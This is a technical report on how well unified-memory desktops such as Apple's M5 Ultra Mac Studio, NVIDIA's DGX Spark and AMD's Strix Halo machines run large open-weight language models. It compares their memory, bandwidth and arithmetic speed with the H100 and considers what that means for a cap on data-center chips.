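# Unified-memory computers such as the Mac Studio as AI inference hardware under a cap on data-center chips

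## Background: running a language model, and what a cap on AI chips leaves out

A unified-memory computer is one whose main processor and graphics processor share a single pool of memory. Most are laptops and small desktops, but a few have enough memory to hold language models that otherwise run in data centers. Apple's top desktop Mac, the M5 Ultra Mac Studio, has up to 512 GB, according to Popular AI's buying guide *M6 Mac mini vs M5 Pro vs M5 Max vs M5 Ultra* (2026), and anyone can buy one. Data centers use expensive, specialized chips, and some proposals for slowing AI development would limit how many of those chips exist or who may hold them. If such a cap came into force, how much AI could people still run on computers it didn't cover?

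### What running a model involves

A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets their values, and inference runs the trained model to produce output without changing them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. These models have become huge. In October 2026, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has one trillion parameters (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

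The model reads and writes text as tokens, units that are often part of a word. For each token, the chip goes through the weights, doing about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, which is very little for a modern chip. Getting the weights to the chip is harder. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, they take up 16 GB, far more than fits in the chip's on-board storage, so the chip has to fetch them from memory again for every token it writes. How long that takes depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second a chip can read from its memory. Cheap storage is too slow for this. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists a flash card's bandwidth as about 4 GB/s, and at that rate even this small model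 would take four seconds per token.

AI hardware is usually compared with the H100, a data-center chip from NVIDIA. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists it at 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, with 80 GB of memory that it reads at about 3.35 TB/s. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 TFLOP/s, but that number assumes "sparsity", a technique that works only when half the weights are zero in a regular pattern. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, advises halving the advertised figure. The same textbook finds that H100s usually reach only 80 to 85% of even that halved peak.

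Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt. Because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start, the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to every token, so arithmetic speed sets the limit. A 10,000-token prompt requires about 160 trillion operations with the 8-billion-parameter model, which take an H100 a sixth of a second at full speed. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to read the weights again for every token. The H100 needs 4.8 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of weights and only 16 microseconds to do the arithmetic, so for one user it can write at most about 210 tokens per second, and its arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time.

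Prefill and decode benefit from such different hardware that large operators often run them on separate chips. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) adds that a long prefill job holds up any decode work on the same chip. The split also works with desktop machines. In *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, Willison describes how the company EXO Labs paired an NVIDIA desktop machine with an earlier-generation Mac Studio, the M3 Ultra. EXO Labs ran prefill on the NVIDIA machine, which had nearly four times the arithmetic speed, and decode on the Mac, which had three times the memory bandwidth.

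During prefill the chip also works out, for every token, intermediate results that later tokens will need. It keeps them in the KV cache (the letters stand for "key" and "value") so as not to compute them afresh at each step. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of the cache for one request as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × tokens × 2 bytes,

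where the heads are parallel channels that look back over the text, the first 2 covers keys and values, and the last is the two bytes of a 16-bit number. For Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters the cache takes 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at about 128,000. Newer designs need much less. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, built its V3 model to store the keys and values in compressed form, and Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, put its cache at 70 KB per token, against 516 KB for the largest Llama 3.1. Over 128,000 tokens that is the difference between 9 GB and 66 GB, which on a desktop can decide whether a long document is usable at all.

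Quantization shrinks the weights by storing each one in fewer bits. A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 35 GB at four. Patel and Singh report that GPTQ, a common method, reduces weights to three or four bits with minimal loss of accuracy. Decode is also faster because the chip fetches fewer bytes.

A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into many small blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any given token. The other experts must stay in memory because the next token may need them. The model therefore needs as much memory as a very large model, but the chip reads only as many bytes per token as it would for a much smaller one. That suits a machine with plenty of memory and middling bandwidth, and Zhao and colleagues make this argument for personal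 computers. They say that DeepSeek-V2, with 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters active, can generate nearly 20 tokens per second or more on a PC with an AI chip, while a conventional model of similar ability, with around 70 billion parameters, all active, typically stays in single digits. They have an interest in the design, but the speed advantage, if not its size, follows from the arithmetic of decode.

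The last idea is batching, or serving many requests at once, which favors the data center. In the time an H100 takes to fetch one 16-bit weight, it could apply that weight to about 300 tokens (989 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second). One user in decode supplies only one token, so an operator can use the idle time to process tokens from other requests with the same read. According to *InfiniLoRA* (2026), a chip needs tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to be fully used in decode, while a single request keeps it busy in prefill. Memory limits the number of requests in a batch because each needs its own KV cache. A hundred requests of 4,000 tokens each to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 would fill about 130 GB with cache alone.

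Macs can batch as well. Barrios (2026), in *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon*, tested a Mac with an M4 Max chip and 128 GB of memory. With a model of 0.6 billion parameters, throughput rose 3.7-fold, from 441 tokens per second with one request to 1,642 with sixteen at once. With a model of 8 billion, it rose 2.6-fold. The gain was smaller for the larger model, and both are far smaller than the models that would justify a 512 GB machine. The larger difference between a desktop and a data center is in who sends the requests. Someone chatting with a model on their own desktop sends one request at a time and gets nothing from batching, while a data center with thousands of customers can keep its batches full. Comparing the two at single-user speed therefore understates the data center's advantage.

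### Why the largest models need many chips

An ordinary desktop graphics card has fast memory but only roughly 24 to 32 GB of it. Mistral's trillion-parameter model takes 500 GB even at four bits per parameter, so its weights alone would need sixteen 32 GB cards. The PC's main memory could hold more, but the card would then have to read the weights over its link to the rest of the machine. NVIDIA rates that link at 128 GB/s on the H100, about 1/26 the speed of the chip's own memory.

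The small memory of a graphics card is a serious obstacle to running the largest models at home, but software can partly get around it. Zhao and colleagues cite KTransformers, a program that runs the complete DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has one consumer graphics card. KTransformers keeps most of the experts in main memory and runs them on the ordinary processor.

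The H100 has the same problem on a larger scale. An eight-chip server has 640 GB of memory, but DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 GB for its weights alone at eight bits per parameter. The weights of Mistral's model take two terabytes at 16 bits, which would fill 25 H100s. Data centers therefore split a model over many chips. Each chip holds a share of the weights, and the chips exchange intermediate results as every token passes through the layers. Ma and Patterson observe that data-center inference usually ran on one chip until language models made the weights too large. During decode, the messages between chips are frequent but small, so the delay on each message matters more than how much data the link can carry. The chips in an H100 server communicate over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection, at 900 GB/s per chip. The cables available for joining several desktops are much slower.

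A single desktop with 512 GB, on the other hand, has as much memory as six H100s and can just barely hold the trillion-parameter model at four bits. Such a machine comes closest to a data-center server in memory but falls well behind in bandwidth and arithmetic speed, so any estimate of its value depends heavily on which of the three measures the estimate uses.

### What a compute cap is, and what it might be for

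A compute cap is a limit, by agreement or law, on how many data-center AI chips anyone may make or hold. Drafts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice the arithmetic speed of an H100 counts as two. One of the most detailed drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The draft restricts the location and use of chips more than their total number, and it deliberately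 excludes ordinary consumer computers.

Scher and colleagues mainly aim to stop the training of more dangerous models, and desktops matter least for that aim. One H100 at full speed would need 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, while a thousand would need twelve days. They argue that verification is practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. However, they expect the exemption to become less safe over time. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year, or more than 200-fold over five years. If that continued, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, which is one reason they want to restrict research on algorithms as well as chips.

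A government might have a different worry, such as mass unemployment, or large numbers of AI systems doing AI research with little human involvement. It would then want to limit how many AI systems run at once, which means limiting inference. A token generated on a home computer counts as much toward that total as one generated in a data center, so consumer machines add to it in proportion to their speed and number. A few thousand desktops would add little to the output of a large stock of data-center chips, but tens of millions might add a significant amount. A stricter cap on data-center chips also makes any given number of desktops a larger share of the total computing capacity.

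For misuse, total capacity may hardly matter, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack may need only one machine and a model that is good enough. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about four months behind closed ones on average. It also finds that the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top score on a widely used index, and the best that runs on a single graphics processor scores twenty-three below. A machine with more memory can therefore run more capable models. A cap on new data-center chips does almost nothing to stop someone who already has the weights and such a machine. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm through inference alone, controls have to cover inference too, and that those controls would be more invasive than anything in their draft.

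So the same exemption for consumer machines could be harmless in a cap on training but leave a large gap in a cap on the number of AI systems at work. Estimating the size of that gap starts with whether a model fits on one machine, how fast it runs there, and how much joining several machines helps. The next step is to convert that performance into an equivalent number of data-center chips and multiply by the number of machines that exist or that manufacturers could build. The remaining questions are how much of that total scattered owners could use together, and whether a cap should count it.

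## The machines and how their shared memory works

In a desktop with a separate graphics card, the main processor (CPU) and the graphics processor (GPU) each have their own memory, so a program has to copy a model's weights to the card before the card can run the model. The main advantage of unified memory is that the GPU can use most of the computer's memory instead of just the small amount on a card. *GreenBench* (2026), a test of language models on an Apple laptop, points out that unified memory also makes the copy unnecessary. That matters less, because the copying happens only once and takes seconds.

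*Silicon Showdown* (2026) gives an example of how much generation slows when a model is slightly too large for a graphics card's memory. The example uses a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and an RTX 5090, an NVIDIA gaming card with 32 GB. At about three bits per weight, the model fit on the card and generated 46.5 tokens per second. At four bits, a quarter of it had to run on the CPU, and the speed fell to 2.3 tokens per second. An M3 Ultra Mac Studio held the whole four-bit model in memory and generated 13.1 tokens per second.

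### Ordinary memory on a wide bus

The current unified-memory machines use LPDDR5X, a low-power type of memory that manufacturers developed for phones and laptops. Each of its data lines carries roughly 8 to 10 billion bits per second. The memory bandwidth is that rate times the number of lines (the bus width), divided by eight to turn bits into bytes. An ordinary desktop PC has 128 lines. The GB10 chip in NVIDIA's DGX Spark desktop has 256 lines at 8.533 billion bits per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (2026), which gives

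256 × 8.533 billion ÷ 8 = 273 GB/s.

Apple doesn't publish the widths of its memory buses, but the bandwidths suggest them. The M5 Max reads memory at 614 GB/s, which matches 512 data lines carrying 9.6 billion bits per second each. The M5 Ultra consists of two M5 Max chips, so it should have 1,024 lines and a bandwidth of 1,229 GB/s, which fits the 1.2 TB/s Apple advertises. The older M3 Ultra's 819 GB/s matches 1,024 lines at 6.4 billion bits per second each, the top speed of LPDDR5, the previous memory type. If that's right, the whole 50 percent gain from the M3 Ultra to the M5 Ultra came from faster memory chips. Tom's Hardware guesses instead that the M3 Ultra had a narrower bus with faster chips, which would give the same bandwidth.

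Wide buses are awkward to build because every line needs its own wire and its own contact on the processor, and at these speeds the wires have to be short. Apple therefore mounts the memory beside the processor, and buyers can't add more later, which Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* lists among the machine's drawbacks. A larger processor has more edge for attaching memory, but a larger piece of silicon is more likely to have a defect.

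Apple builds its Ultra chips by joining smaller pieces, called dies. The M3 Ultra consists of two M3 Max dies. The M5 Ultra has four dies because it joins two M5 Max chips, which have two each. Apple (2026) reports that the connection between the dies carries more than 4.4 TB/s. That is over three times the memory bandwidth, so a GPU core in one half of the chip can read memory attached to the other half without the connection slowing it down. Programs can treat the four dies as one processor.

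Processors that share memory also share its bandwidth. *Bandwidth, Not FLOPS* (Bergach, 2026) tested the M6, the small chip in Apple's Mac mini, on a signal-processing task. Running the CPU's matrix unit alongside the GPU gained nothing, because both were limited by the same memory bandwidth. Bergach also measured 150 GB/s from the GPU, while Apple advertises up to 170 GB/s. With the same shortfall, the M5 Ultra would reach about 1.1 TB/s.

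### How data-center memory differs

Data-center chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack several memory dies and mount the stacks next to the processor on a shared slab of silicon, which has room for thousands of very fine wires. Each stack in an H100 has 1,024 data lines, as many as the whole M5 Ultra probably has, and the H100 uses five stacks. Each line is slower than an LPDDR5X line, but the H100 has so many that it reads 3.35 TB/s, nearly three times as much as the M5 Ultra.

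On the other hand, each data-center chip has much less memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) lists 80 GB for an H100 and 180 GB for the newer B200, while the M5 Ultra has up to 512 GB. HBM is also expensive and hard to get. Yuan and Long say that manufacturers have sold out of HBM and the packaging it requires into 2026 and 2027. They are arguing for a rival chip that uses ordinary memory, so the shortage helps their case, but it does constrain data-center chips. Machines with LPDDR5X avoid this shortage, although ordinary memory has been scarce in 2026 too.

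The two designs differ most in how long the chip takes to read its full memory. An H100 can read its 80 GB in 24 milliseconds, while the M5 Ultra needs about 420 milliseconds to read 512 GB. If a model filled the Mac's memory and used every weight for every token, the Mac could generate at most 2.4 tokens per second. Mixture-of-experts models avoid this problem by using only some of their weights for each token, and they are the main reason so much relatively slow memory is useful.

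Yuan and Long also compare chips by arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory. The H100 has 12.4 TFLOP/s per gigabyte, while a 512 GB M5 Ultra has only about 0.25, based on the speed estimate below. A compute cap that counts chips by arithmetic speed would therefore give a large-memory Mac very little weight relative to the size of the models it can hold.

### Apple's largest chips

Apple introduced the M1 Ultra in 2022 with up to 128 GB of memory and 800 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The M2 Ultra raised the memory limit to 192 GB, and the M3 Ultra raised it to 512 GB in March 2025. Bandwidth hardly changed across the three. Apple skipped an M4 Ultra and announced the M5 Ultra on 25 August 2026, which is faster but has the same 512 GB limit. The first M5 Ultra machines came out in September with at most 256 GB, and Apple (2026) scheduled the 512 GB version for late October.

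The Mac Studio also comes with an M5 Max, which has half as many GPU cores, half the bandwidth and up to 128 GB of memory. The M6 is newer than either but far smaller, with at most 32 GB, so a higher number in the name doesn't mean a more capable machine for this purpose.

### What the Neural Accelerators add

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Before the M5 generation, Apple's GPUs did it on their general-purpose arithmetic units. Each core of an M5 GPU adds a unit just for matrix multiplication, which Apple calls a Neural Accelerator. NVIDIA's GPUs have had similar units, called tensor cores, for years.

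In *Investigating the GPU Neural Accelerators on Apple A19/M5*, Zakharko (2025) measured the accelerators on an iPhone 17, whose A19 chip was the first to have them. Each GPU core did about 1,000 16-bit operations per clock cycle. Zakharko uses Apple's patents to explain this figure. A core has four sections, each section works on 32 results at a time, and for each result it multiplies four pairs of numbers and adds the products. That makes 4 × 32 × 4 = 512 multiplications and as many additions, or 1,024 operations per cycle. The ordinary 32-bit units in the same core can do 256. With 8-bit whole numbers, the accelerators ran at nearly double their 16-bit rate.

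The accelerators speed up prefill but not decode. Waschkowski, Rathnayaka and Wesemann (2026), in *BaseRT*, confirmed this on a laptop with an M5 Pro. Their program, written to use the accelerators, processed prompts up to 6.4 times as fast as the widely used program llama.cpp. It decoded at most 1.75 times as fast, an advantage they attribute to other improvements. Apple says the M5 Ultra processes prompts up to four times as fast as the M3 Ultra.

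The name is easy to confuse with the Neural Engine, a separate processor that every recent Mac also has. The Neural Engine uses the same pool of memory, but the size of every calculation it runs must be set in advance. Benazir and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs*, explain that this suits mixture-of-experts models badly, because the router determines only at run time how many tokens each expert receives. Their method moves much of the prefill work to the Neural Engine and reduces delay by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6 compared with other methods, but their main aim was to keep the GPU free for other tasks. Most people who run large models on a Mac use the GPU.

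### How fast the M5 Ultra calculates

Apple doesn't publish an arithmetic speed for the M5 Ultra, only ratios to older chips. It says the chip has 4.3 times the peak AI performance of the M3 Ultra in its Mac Studio announcement, and 4.5 times in its chip announcement. EXO Labs, whose experiment with paired machines Willison described, put the M3 Ultra at 26 TFLOP/s. Multiplying that speed by Apple's ratios gives an estimate of 112 to 117 TFLOP/s for the M5 Ultra.

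Other measurements lead to similar numbers:

- Zakharko estimates 70 TFLOP/s for the M5 Max, from the iPhone's rate per core and an assumed clock speed of 1.75 GHz. Two M5 Max chips would reach 140.
- Bergach measured up to 19.6 TFLOP/s on the M6, which has 12 GPU cores. At the same speed per core, the M5 Ultra's 80 cores would reach 131. The M6 comes from a newer manufacturing process, so its cores may not run at quite the same speed.
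- *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) reports 15 TFLOP/s for an M4 Max, which has no Neural Accelerators. Apple says that the M5 Max processes prompts up to 3.9 times as fast. That implies 58.5 TFLOP/s for one M5 Max and 117 for two.

A reasonable range for the M5 Ultra is therefore 110 to 140 TFLOP/s, between a ninth and a seventh of an H100. Yuan and Long's figure for the M3 Ultra would imply a much higher speed. They assume that the M3 Ultra does 16-bit arithmetic at twice its 32-bit rate, which gives it about 65 TFLOP/s, and Apple's ratio would then put the M5 Ultra at 280. But according to Zakharko, Apple's GPUs could not run two 16-bit instructions at once until the A19 and M5. A speed of 280 would also require about twice as many operations per core as Zakharko measured.

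These are peak speeds, and real programs have trouble reaching them. Zakharko calculates that a core would need about 93 GB/s of data to keep its accelerator busy if it fetched every number from memory each time. For 80 cores that is 7.5 TB/s, six times what the M5 Ultra's memory can deliver, so programs have to reuse data while it's still on the chip. In Bergach's tests, the M6 fell from 19.6 to 11 TFLOP/s as the matrices grew.

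Well-written software can still come fairly close. On the M5 Pro, Waschkowski and colleagues' program read prompts at about 500 tokens per second with a 27-billion-parameter model. At two operations per parameter for each token, that is about 27 TFLOP/s. The M5 Pro has at most a quarter of the M5 Ultra's GPU cores, so the M5 Ultra would reach at least 107 TFLOP/s at the same efficiency.

### NVIDIA's and AMD's machines

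The DGX Spark is a small desktop with 128 GB of unified memory, and other companies sell nearly identical machines, such as Dell's Pro Precision. EXO Labs put its speed at 100 TFLOP/s, and Yuan and Long's figures imply 125, so it does arithmetic about as fast as the M5 Ultra. The Mac has 80 GPU cores and the Spark's GB10 chip has 48, but NVIDIA's cores run at about 2.45 GHz, about 40 percent faster than Zakharko's estimate for Apple's. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio* predicts that the Mac will be well ahead because it has more cores.

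The DGX Spark falls behind the Mac in memory, with a quarter of its maximum capacity and less than a quarter of its bandwidth. The Spark can do 370 to 460 operations for every byte it reads, while the M5 Ultra can do 90 to 115 and the H100 about 300. In decode, the GB10 wastes most of its arithmetic speed unless it serves a great many requests at once.

In June 2026 NVIDIA announced the RTX Spark, which puts the same chip into laptops and compact desktops. It has 128 GB of memory and a reported memory bandwidth of 300 GB/s. Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra is one of the first machines to use it. NVIDIA has also introduced a DGX Spark with only 64 GB in response to the memory shortage.

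Several makers sell small desktops with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chip (Strix Halo). It has 128 GB of memory and 256 GB/s of memory bandwidth, close to the DGX Spark, but is much slower at arithmetic. Tom's Hardware lists it at 14.8 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, about half the 30 TFLOP/s of the GB10, the DGX Spark's chip. The AMD chip is faster with 16-bit numbers, so the 32-bit figure understates its speed relative to the other machines.

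All of these machines have at most 128 GB of memory, so only the larger Macs can hold the largest open-weight models on their own. NVIDIA also sells a desktop with more memory, the DGX Station, but it contains a data-center GPU with HBM, so a cap on data-center chips would presumably cover it.

| Machine | Maximum memory | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit arithmetic speed | Power draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
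| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 GB | 1,229 GB/s | 110–140 TFLOP/s (estimate) | probably near the M3 Ultra's |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 55–70 TFLOP/s (estimate) | – |
| Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | 512 GB | 819 GB/s | 26 TFLOP/s | 9 W idle, 270 W maximum |
| DGX Spark (GB10) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 100–125 TFLOP/s | – |
| RTX Spark | 128 GB | about 300 GB/s | about 125 TFLOP/s | – |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 14.8 TFLOP/s in 32-bit | – |
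| H100, for comparison | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 989 TFLOP/s | about 625 W with its share of the server |

Power is the hardest column to fill, because makers often quote the limit of the chip or the power supply rather than what the whole computer draws. The M3 Ultra figures are Apple's, as cited in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (2026). Geerling, in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, also measured under 10 W at idle, and found that one M3 Ultra outperformed a whole cluster of Framework desktops with AMD's chip while using half the power. The M5 Ultra has the same case, which limits how much heat it can shed. The H100 figure is one-eighth of the 5 kW that Yuan and Long assume for an eight-chip server in decode. A Mac Studio needs no special wiring or cooling, and its power use wouldn't stand out in a home or an office.

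### The software each machine depends on

On a Mac, most people run models with MLX or llama.cpp. MLX is Apple's open-source framework for machine learning. It can compress models, and Apple says reducing the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model to four bits each takes a few seconds. llama.cpp is an independent open-source program that also runs on NVIDIA and AMD hardware, so Tom's Hardware used it to compare the M5 Ultra with the GB10. Many users never deal with either directly, because apps such as LM Studio run them in the background. In August 2026 Apple added another framework, Core AI, for building models into apps.

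The Neural Accelerators work only with code written for Metal 4, the latest version of Apple's programming interface for GPUs, and how much a Mac gains from them still depends on the program it runs. With one mixture-of-experts model of 30 billion parameters, Waschkowski and colleagues' program read short prompts 3.9 times as fast as MLX. With the 27-billion-parameter model and a prompt of 2,048 tokens, it was only 2 percent faster. The researchers work for the company that makes the program, but the 2 percent lead suggests that MLX already uses the accelerators well in some cases. A Mac bought in 2026 may still get faster at prefill as the software improves. Its decode speed has less room to increase because the better programs already run close to the memory's limit on larger models.

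NVIDIA's machines use the company's CUDA programming platform, as do its data-center chips. Most AI software supports CUDA first, and Tom's Hardware gives this broad compatibility as a main reason to like GB10 machines even though they generate tokens slowly. A DGX Spark can run the same server programs as a data center, including vLLM, which is built to handle many requests at once.

When several people share a machine, the choice of program can matter as much as the hardware. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* compared an M3 Ultra running LM Studio with a server running vLLM on two older NVIDIA data-center chips. Only the server could answer requests in parallel. The Mac's limit came from its setup rather than its hardware, since Barrios got an M4 Max to serve sixteen requests at once.

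### Which of them are consumer goods

Laptops with the RTX Spark and small desktops with AMD's chip are ordinary consumer goods. The Mac Studio with an M5 Max is too, and Apple sells it to musicians, photographers and programmers. The large M5 Ultra machines are harder to classify. MacStories' *The Potential of M6 and M5 Ultra for Local AI on macOS* expected the largest to cost more than $20,000 but noted that any consumer could, in theory, buy one off the shelf. Tom's Hardware considers even the 256 GB version "effectively" an enterprise device that a business might use as a remote server.

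NVIDIA aims the DGX Spark at AI developers, but ordinary electronics stores also sell GB10 machines. A rule that covered the DGX Spark as professional equipment but exempted the RTX Spark would treat the same silicon differently depending on which machine it was in. A better test for judging a cap is whether a private person can buy the machine without special permission and whether it contains a data-center chip. By that test, every machine in the table except the H100 is a consumer product, including the 512 GB Mac Studio.

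## Checking whether a model fits, and how capable the models that fit are

A model runs well on one machine only if its weights, its KV cache and some working space all fit in the memory that the GPU can use. The weights are usually by far the largest part:

bytes of weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

By this formula, a model with 100 billion parameters takes 50 GB at four bits. Real files are somewhat larger because they also store a scaling factor for each small group of weights. In MXFP4, a common four-bit format, every 32 weights share an eight-bit scale, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight. Developers also tend to keep a few sensitive layers at higher precision. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, uses 0.54 bytes per parameter as typical of four-bit models, so the 100-billion-parameter model would need 54 GB.

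The KV cache and working space also take up memory. For a 32 GB gaming card, Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for the cache of a Llama-type model at 8,000 tokens and about 2 GB for working space. The remaining 23 GB can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer and can average 20,000 tokens per answer. At that length the cache takes about 16 GB, which is half of the gaming card's memory but a small part of a large Mac's.

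### The limit macOS sets

The operating system and other programs need memory too, so macOS limits how much the GPU can hold. According to the networking company Pinggy, the default limit is typically around 75 percent of installed memory, which is about 384 GB on a 512 GB Mac. Owners can raise the limit with a single command, given in the MLX documentation, but the new limit must stay below the total memory.

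Raising the limit too far may crash the whole computer. macOS can shut down an ordinary program that asks for too much memory, but it can't reclaim memory it has reserved for the GPU. Kartit, a developer whose Mac crashed while running a model, blames a bug in Apple's GPU driver and argues against the common advice to raise the limit.

The table below shows roughly the largest four-bit model a Mac of each memory size can hold. The estimates use Epoch AI's figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter and set aside 10 GB for the cache and working space. The 90 percent column is an assumption about the largest share of memory a risk-tolerant owner would use.

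| Installed memory | GPU's default share | Largest model at the default | Largest model with the limit at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 GB | 96 GB | 160 billion parameters | 195 billion |
| 256 GB | 192 GB | 340 billion | 410 billion |
| 512 GB | 384 GB | 690 billion | 835 billion |

These limits are slightly too strict because makers count memory in units about 7 percent larger than the gigabytes people use for file sizes. The difference matters only for models very close to the limit.

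### The sum for real models

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is an example of a model for a mid-sized machine. DeepSeek lists it at 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the weights take about 153 GB, which is too much for a 128 GB machine but fits on a 256 GB Mac without changing the default limit.

DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. Its weights would take 362 GB at the typical four-bit rate, but a common four-bit version takes about 404 GB because it keeps more of them at higher precision. R1 has the same compact cache as V3, about 9 GB at 128,000 tokens, so the total is around 415 GB. A 512 GB Mac can hold that only if the owner raises the limit.

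A model with a trillion parameters is too large for one Mac at four bits per weight. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, the weights of Mistral's Large 4 take 540 GB, more than the 500 GB that the simple formula gives. The owner would need a second Mac or a version with about three bits per weight.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs two 512 GB Macs. DeepSeek lists the preview version at 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 GB at exactly four bits each and about 864 GB at the typical rate. SemiAnalysis notes that DeepSeek lists the final August version at 1.7 trillion, or about 918 GB at the typical rate. The two Macs' GPUs can use 768 GB by default and 922 GB if the owner raises the limit to 90 percent of memory, so the final version would leave almost nothing for the cache unless the owner raised the limit further. The cache is small, however. DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs a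 tenth as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2. For V4-Pro, that would be roughly 7 GB if V3.2 uses about as much per token as V3.

The largest open-weight model is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, with weights in MXFP4. The published files take about 1.56 TB. Three Macs have 1,536 GB in total, which is too little even before macOS uses any. Four have 2,048 GB, but their default limits add up to only about the size of the weights, so the owner would want to raise those limits as well.

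| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at about four bits | Smallest Mac setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 153 GB | one with 256 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 362–404 GB | one with 512 GB |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | – | 540 GB | two with 512 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6–1.7 trillion | 49 billion | 800–918 GB | two with 512 GB |
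| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,560 GB | four with 512 GB |

### What fewer bits cost in quality

A four-bit weight can take 16 values, a three-bit weight 8 and a two-bit weight only 4. Each bit removed therefore doubles the spacing between values, and rounding errors grow in proportion.

Quantizing a model to four bits now causes little loss in quality, and for some models almost none. DeepSeek released both V4 models with their experts already in a four-bit format and most other weights in eight bits. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 to account for quantization from its first round of fine-tuning onward, so that the model could adjust to the rounding. Someone who runs any of these models at home at four bits is using the same weights the developer released. For models released at higher precision, Patel and Singh's finding of minimal loss at three or four bits still applies.

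Lower precision would let much larger models fit. At two bits, with the same overhead as before, V4-Pro would take about 430 GB and fit on one 512 GB Mac, and Kimi K3 would take about 760 GB and fit on two. But Epoch AI cautions that extreme quantization tends to reduce quality a lot. It doesn't estimate the loss, which varies with the model and the method.

An analyst can still work out how much loss would make a two-bit model pointless. The owner of a 512 GB Mac could run V4-Flash at its full released precision instead. So a two-bit V4-Pro is worth having only if it loses less than the difference between the two models. DeepSeek's own scores, at the highest reasoning effort, show how large that difference is:

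| Test | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 88.1 | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 79.0 | 80.6 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks at a command line) | 56.9 | 67.9 | 65.4 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (factual recall) | 34.1 | 57.9 | 46.2 |

On science questions and bug fixing, a loss of two points would cancel the larger model's advantage. On factual recall, the two-bit version could lose more than 20 points and still score higher, which makes sense because a model with more parameters can store more facts. Heavy quantization is therefore a poor choice for someone who mainly wants reasoning or code, but it may suit someone who needs broad knowledge without internet access.

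Flash comes close to Pro partly by generating more text. With reasoning turned off, its GPQA score falls from 88.1 to 71.2. For the highest reasoning effort, DeepSeek recommends room for at least 384,000 tokens. The smaller model saves memory but may need many more tokens per answer, which would take a long time on a slow machine.

### Reading weights from the drive

A model that doesn't fit in memory can still run if the program reads the remaining weights from the solid-state drive. The usual method is memory mapping, in which the operating system treats a file on the drive as if it were memory and loads each piece when the program asks for it. The training company KodeKloud warns its students that a large model run this way may seem to work but then become unresponsive, because the computer constantly swaps pieces in and out of memory.

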